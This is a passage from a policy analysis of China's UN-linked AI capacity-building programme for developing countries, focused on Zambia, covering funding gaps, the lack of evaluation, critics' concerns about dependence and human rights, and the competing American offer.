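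The rest of the list is much harder to cover with short courses in China. The financing report distinguishes between the skills needed to build AI models, adapt existing ones and use AI tools at work, and it suggests training programmes at local universities, with incentives for graduates to stay in the country. It also says private investors are unlikely to pay for the basics at the two lowest tiers, because the returns are too low for the risk. The likely sources of funding are domestic revenue, philanthropy and aid, but China has attached no budget to the Action Plan. A tier 0 country could receive its full share of the 5,000 places, the use of a regional centre and a copy of MAZU, and still lack the computing, data and staff to reach tier 1.

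China's most valuable contribution may lie outside the Action Plan, in the capable AI models that Chinese companies give away for anyone to download and adapt. The financing report describes such models as a way for poorer countries to save time and money, and at the second workshop Ma praised one of them, DeepSeek, for being open source and low-cost. But any country can download these models whether or not it sends officials to Shanghai, so it is hard to call them a result of the Action Plan. Downloading a model is also not enough. The Panel found that AI systems perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and that in some languages with little data users can get around safety protections more easily. A country can check how well a system works in its own languages by using test sets developed with native speakers, according to the UN Innovation Network's summary. The Action Plan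 offers cooperation on language resources, and delivering that would probably do more for lasting capacity than another round of site visits.

No independent evaluation of China's AI courses appears to exist. Published accounts come mostly from the organisers and Chinese state media, and they quote participants who were still on the course and could not yet know whether it had been useful. A basic evaluation would not be difficult. An evaluator could ask the 37 people from the second workshop whether they still work on AI policy, what they have used from the course, and whether their government has since adopted a strategy or started a project with a Chinese partner. Comparing their countries with similar ones that sent nobody would help separate the effect of the course from the general trend of adopting AI strategies. The UN is well placed to do this, since its Secretariat co-hosted the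 first workshop and its digital office sent experts to the second.

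## What do countries of the Global South say, and what do critics say?

Officials from the Global South who speak at the Group's meetings generally thank China. Some of them, and others elsewhere, also ask for things a short course cannot provide, such as data centres, joint research and AI that works in African languages. Critics say that China wants influence and customers, that poorer countries will depend on Chinese suppliers, and that an emphasis on sovereignty weakens human rights. The United States, which co-sponsored Resolution 78/311 in 2024, now rejects global governance of AI and offers developing countries American technology instead.

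### What Zambia has asked for

Zambia's most specific request came from Chola Milambo, its ambassador to the UN, at the Group's meeting in May 2026. *Zambia Reaffirms Commitment to Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at UN Event* (2026), by Zambia's Permanent Mission to the UN, reports that he called for investment in local engineers, technicians and institutions. He also said developing countries should move past asking whether to engage with AI and work out how to do so fairly, in line with their own priorities. According to the news site iAfrica, the investment was meant to let countries shape how AI is used rather than simply receive it.

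Milambo told the Group's 2025 side event that AI capacity-building should be part of a country's wider digital plans and needs "genuine partnerships" (Zhang, 2025, *UN Group of Friends reiterates AI commitment*). Week-long courses in China for 20 or more countries at once do not fit that description very well.

Other Zambian statements are more general. At the launch in December 2024, Prudence Kaoma, the acting permanent secretary, asked all countries to support the Group, according to He Yin of the People's Daily. In a November 2026 interview with Ding, Brilliant Habeenzu of the technology ministry praised China's role in international cooperation and warned that uneven progress in AI could widen the gap between countries. Felix Mutati, the technology minister, attended the September 2024 meeting, but neither government seems to have published any remarks he made there. No Zambian official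 appears to have said publicly how much money or computing power the country wants from the programme.

### Thanks and requests from elsewhere

At the 2025 side event, Pakistan's ambassador, Asim Iftikhar Ahmad, said he appreciated models such as China's DeepSeek. Zimbabwe's ambassador, Taonga Mushayavanhu, asked for universities and research institutes in the Global South to work together more closely to produce AI suited to local needs. Costa Rica's ambassador, Maritza Chan Valverde, also spoke, but neither Zhang nor the China Association for Science and Technology reports what she said.

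Delegates called for a framework for cooperation at a meeting in 2025, according to the association, and still hoped to establish one at a meeting in 2026, according to Fudan University. Neither account names the delegates. The repetition suggests that the Group had not established a framework in the meantime.

The most detailed requests for infrastructure come from outside the Group. Robert Lisinge, a director at the UN Economic Commission for Africa, asked partners to help build data centres in Africa where researchers could train their own models. In Xinhua's *AI partnership with China creates opportunities for Africa's socioeconomic dev't* (2026), he said that only 2 per cent of African data is stored on the continent and that less than 1 per cent of internet content is in indigenous African languages. Johnson Tamunopreye Bareyi, Nigeria's director of e-government, wants Chinese help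 with both skills and infrastructure, according to China Economic Net's *Can China-Africa AI cooperation turn access into local capability?* (2026). When the outlet asked how much computing capacity Nigeria had built, Bareyi cited training schemes and gave no figure.

Published comments from participants in the numbered workshops are less useful. CGTN described foreign officials as "impressed" in its headline on the second course, which gives little information about what they needed or later used.

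### Who chooses the quotations

Most of these statements reached the public through Chinese state media or the organisers, who decide what to quote. In its account of the May 2026 meeting, Fudan reports that Milambo asked for inclusivity and equity, but omits his one concrete request, which was for investment in local engineers, technicians and institutions. Fudan may only have been keeping its summary short.

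The selection of favourable views is more obvious in a round-up that Xinhua published after Xi's speech in Shanghai in July 2026. It quotes 18 people who work outside China, including a Serbian minister, the mayor of Melbourne and several African academics, and all of them approve of what Xi said. They may well mean it, and diplomats thank their hosts at Western events too, but their unanimity is better evidence of how the editors chose quotes than of opinion abroad.

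Chinese outlets sometimes report problems, as China Economic Net did with Nigeria. The UN has fuller records. UN Web TV's *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence* covers an hour and 45 minutes of the September 2024 meeting, and UN Web TV lists more than three hours for the Group's launch.

Speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate are a better guide to what governments want, because governments publish the texts themselves. Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) found in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* that governments outside the Western AI powers and China asked in September 2026 for both access to AI and a greater role in making its rules. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, wanted a UN convention. Pakistan supported calls to slow the most advanced AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of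 gatekeeping".

### Influence and markets

Ninsiima (2026) argues in *How China-Africa Relations Are Shaping the Geopolitics of AI* that China's AI diplomacy should be seen alongside its other business in Africa. China is the continent's largest bilateral creditor. Chinese firms hold large stakes in Congolese copper mines, and one has approval to build a germanium plant in Namibia; AI hardware needs both metals. China also finances digital networks, and developers in Uganda, Kenya and Nigeria increasingly build on Chinese models. Ninsiima counts education among the ways China has deepened these ties, though not among the most important. If that is right, free courses for officials also help build a market for Chinese technology.

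Chinese sources give some support to this view. *China upholds fair, inclusive AI development of world* (He, 2025) lists Chinese companies' work on building smart cities in the United Arab Emirates and making Saudi firms more efficient as part of China's contribution to fair AI development. Both countries are rich, and the work sounds like ordinary commerce.

Training and sales also overlap in Zambia, where an AI supplier has trained its own customers. The Chinese technology company Huawei signed an agreement in 2026 to bring AI-powered services to all 25 government ministries, according to ITWeb Africa's *Zambia signs pact with Huawei to drive AI-powered e-gov't*. Xinhua's *Huawei launches program to boost Zambia's AI capacity in public services* (2026) reported that the company began training Zambian officials and policymakers that November, in subjects including AI data centres and large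 language models. Percy Chinyama, who heads the state agency that signed the agreement, urged officials to embrace AI. Neither scheme appears to be part of the Action Plan.

Influence can also take a softer form. In October 2026, Mulungushi University in Zambia opened Africa's first AI-focused Confucius Institute, a type of Chinese-backed language and culture centre. Kingsley Kalusha, who leads an association of Zambians who studied in China, expects the institute to build local capacity, according to Xinhua's *AI-focused Confucius Institute to advance Zambia-China cooperation* (2026).

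The best reply is that China can pursue its own interests while Zambia benefits. A ministry that replaces paper files with a working database is better off whoever sold the software. The US government openly calls its own offer an exports programme. The objection is strongest where officials hear from only one company, and governments can deal with that by paying for independent advice and inviting competing bids.

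### Dependence on one supplier

*Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, an op-ed from the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA), argues that the owner of AI infrastructure sets the terms for everyone else. A country can pass data laws and publish an AI strategy and still have little control if foreign companies own the models and the computers. In *'Not Even a Producer of Data'* (Whitehead, 2026), the researcher Yves Kokou similarly argues that African countries should not settle for consuming AI or even supplying its data.

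SAIIA worries most about dependence on American companies, and it sees Chinese models as a real but partial gain. Washington cannot switch off a model a country has already downloaded, which is why Malaysia built its national AI programme on DeepSeek. But Chinese firms have begun to withhold their best systems, and a downloaded model still needs chips that someone else makes.

China answers that its help is meant to lead to independent development, the goal set in its Progress Report. Experts cited in China Daily's *Chinese AI gains ground in Africa* (2026) say African developers can adapt free models for local uses at low cost. Biometric Update's *Zambia deepens digital sovereignty push with Huawei AI partnership* reports that, according to Zambia's vice-president, Mutale Nalumango, Zambia and Huawei will jointly invest in a national data centre so that critical data can stay in the country.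 Keeping the data there would help Zambia apply its own law to it, but would not by itself give Zambia the skills to run the centre or replace Huawei's equipment.

Working with several suppliers is a more convincing answer. *South Africa Will Not Pick a Side* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the country's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, has refused to align it with either Washington or Beijing on AI. Virdika Rizky Utama, who directs an Indonesian think tank, told Xinhua that China's planned application centres could themselves reduce developing countries' reliance on a few technology platforms.

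Zambia also avoids committing itself to a single partner. Mutati has discussed a joint fund for AI and mining research with South Africa, according to ITWeb Africa's *Zambia, SA strengthen innovation ties*. ISS Africa's *Can Zambia capitalise on intensifying great power rivalry?* describes China, the European Union and the United States all courting the country. In May 2026, Zambia's foreign minister, Mulambo Haimbe, rejected parts of a proposed $2 billion health agreement with the United States. According to Mining Focus Africa's *Zambia Rejects US Conditions Tied to Health and Critical Minerals Negotiations*, Haimbe said these parts included demands to share citizens' data and to favour American mining companies.

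Bargaining takes expertise, however. Research from Zambia, published by Georgetown University's Africa-China Initiative in 2023, found that Zambian choices shape Chinese digital projects, but that ministries had poor project records and had lost many of the officials who knew how to deal with Chinese suppliers. These findings support more training, provided it covers contracts and procurement as well as the technology.

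### Sovereignty and human rights

The legal scholar Larry Catá Backer sees the Action Plan as the start of an international system with China at its core. *AI Within the Cognitive Cage of the "Official" (士)* (Backer, 2025) argues that China's broader 2025 plan would put the state in charge of AI and make markets serve its purposes. That plan also calls for respect for "national sovereignty and developmental differences".

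A human-rights objection follows from Backer's, although Backer does not put it in those terms. A government that directs AI can use it to monitor its critics. If each country also judges AI by its own conditions and values, as Wang's speech can be read to suggest, those critics have no outside standard to appeal to. The Action Plan does not mention human rights, which makes this worry more reasonable.

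Supporters can reply that the present standards are hardly universal either. According to SAIIA, fewer than one in ten AI governance frameworks originate in the Global South. Sovereignty can also protect citizens, as when Haimbe refused to share Zambians' data, citing constitutional concerns. China's 2025 plan also calls for privacy protection and regular safety assessments of AI in public services.

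But in Haimbe's case the pressure came from abroad. Sovereignty offers no such protection to a Zambian whose own ministry misuses an AI system. That person would need courts, a data-protection law and officials willing to enforce it. China could easily answer much of this objection if its courses taught the human-rights provisions of Resolution 78/311, which it tabled.

### Small or vague offers

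SAIIA complains that none of the recent declarations and new bodies, including WAICO, has added a chip factory or a megawatt of power. The same criticism could apply to a week-long course. Even the 5,000 training places Xi pledged in 2026 are few for the whole developing world.

The best defence of the 5,000 training places is that a few well-chosen trainees can teach many others. Osama Abdelraouf, who heads an AI faculty at Egypt's Menoufia University, told Xinhua that the places' value lay in producing people who could pass on their knowledge and build research platforms.

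In one small example from Ethiopia, Kedir Yassin Hussen, an academic at the University of Gondar, attended a course in Beijing and in May 2026 spent six days teaching colleagues and students what he had learned, China Economic Net reported. A Beijing research academy ran the course with Peking University and an African Union research council for lecturers from ten African countries; it was not one of the foreign ministry's workshops. It included practical work and access to computing, and the organisers expected participants to develop courses at home.

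The foreign ministry could copy most of that design, but the same article shows that it would still leave gaps. Fitsum Assamnew Andargie, who runs an AI laboratory at Addis Ababa University, said demand rose quickly once students could use the laboratory's servers, and the laboratory then needed staff and procedures to allocate computing time. Researchers also spent more effort on experiments than on services other people could use. Khaled Ghedira, vice-chair of the African Union council, said lasting results would require African institutions to own the work.

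### The American position

American policy has changed most on the role of the UN. In 2024 the United States led the General Assembly's first AI resolution, co-sponsored China's resolution and attended the Group's launch. In February 2026 the White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a summit in New Delhi that "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

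Kratsios still acknowledged that developing countries were falling behind. His remedy was for them to adopt AI quickly, particularly in health, education and farming, and to aim for "strategic autonomy" rather than full self-sufficiency. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists several American offers:

- packages of American AI technology for foreign buyers, which can include products from the buyer country's own leading AI companies
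- a Tech Prosperity Corps, part of the Peace Corps, whose volunteers would help partner countries use AI in public services
- a new US Treasury fund at the World Bank to help countries overcome barriers to adopting AI
- new financing programmes at the Export-Import Bank and other US agencies

The White House does not say how much funding it will provide or which countries will receive it, so the charge of vagueness applies to the American plan as well as China's. The plan also ties the volunteers to countries that import American AI. One advantage over China's workshops, which bring one official per country to a classroom abroad, is that the volunteers would work alongside local staff on real systems.

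The dependence objection applies to the American offer too. Kratsios said the United States wanted to work with local languages and data and was not seeking to lock in customers, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Ties AI Exports Standards Financing to New Global Strategies*. *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2026) counters that Washington is offering sovereignty on its own terms while many countries are trying to depend on it less.

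The consensus of 2024 has also weakened at the UN. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the US and EU objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russia's deputy UN ambassador says in Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) that Russia drafted the text. The vote shows that developing countries do not vote as a bloc on AI rules, since at least 55 of the Group of 77's 134 members did not vote in favour. Because the draft was about governance, the result does not show that support for capacity-building has collapsed.

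### A say in the rules, or access to technology?

*Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South* (2026), published on the Chinese state website China.org.cn, makes the strongest claim for a greater Global South say, describing the founding of WAICO as a profound shift in global technology governance. Zambia wants such a shift, and Milambo has urged developing countries to actively help shape how AI is adopted and governed, Efficacy News reported. SAIIA accepts that WAICO and similar initiatives create room for alternative rules, but doubts that countries can make much use of that room while others own the computing hardware.

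So far the Group of Friends has mainly offered access to courses, experts and contacts, and has made no rules. WAICO will give its members a vote once its treaty takes effect, but that vote will not bind the United States, which stayed out. According to SAIIA, the United States has about three-quarters of the high-performance computing used to train advanced AI.

Zambia's clearest role in writing international AI rules came through the UN itself. Milambo co-facilitated the talks that produced the Global Digital Compact, according to *H.E. Ambassador Chola Milambo, PhD*, from the Permanent Mission of Zambia to the UN. Those talks ended before the Group first met.

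Access could still lead to influence if countries use it to bargain together. SAIIA suggests that the BRICS countries use money from their New Development Bank to fund shared computing and negotiate jointly for chips. Unlike training places, this would give them something they could withhold when they negotiate.
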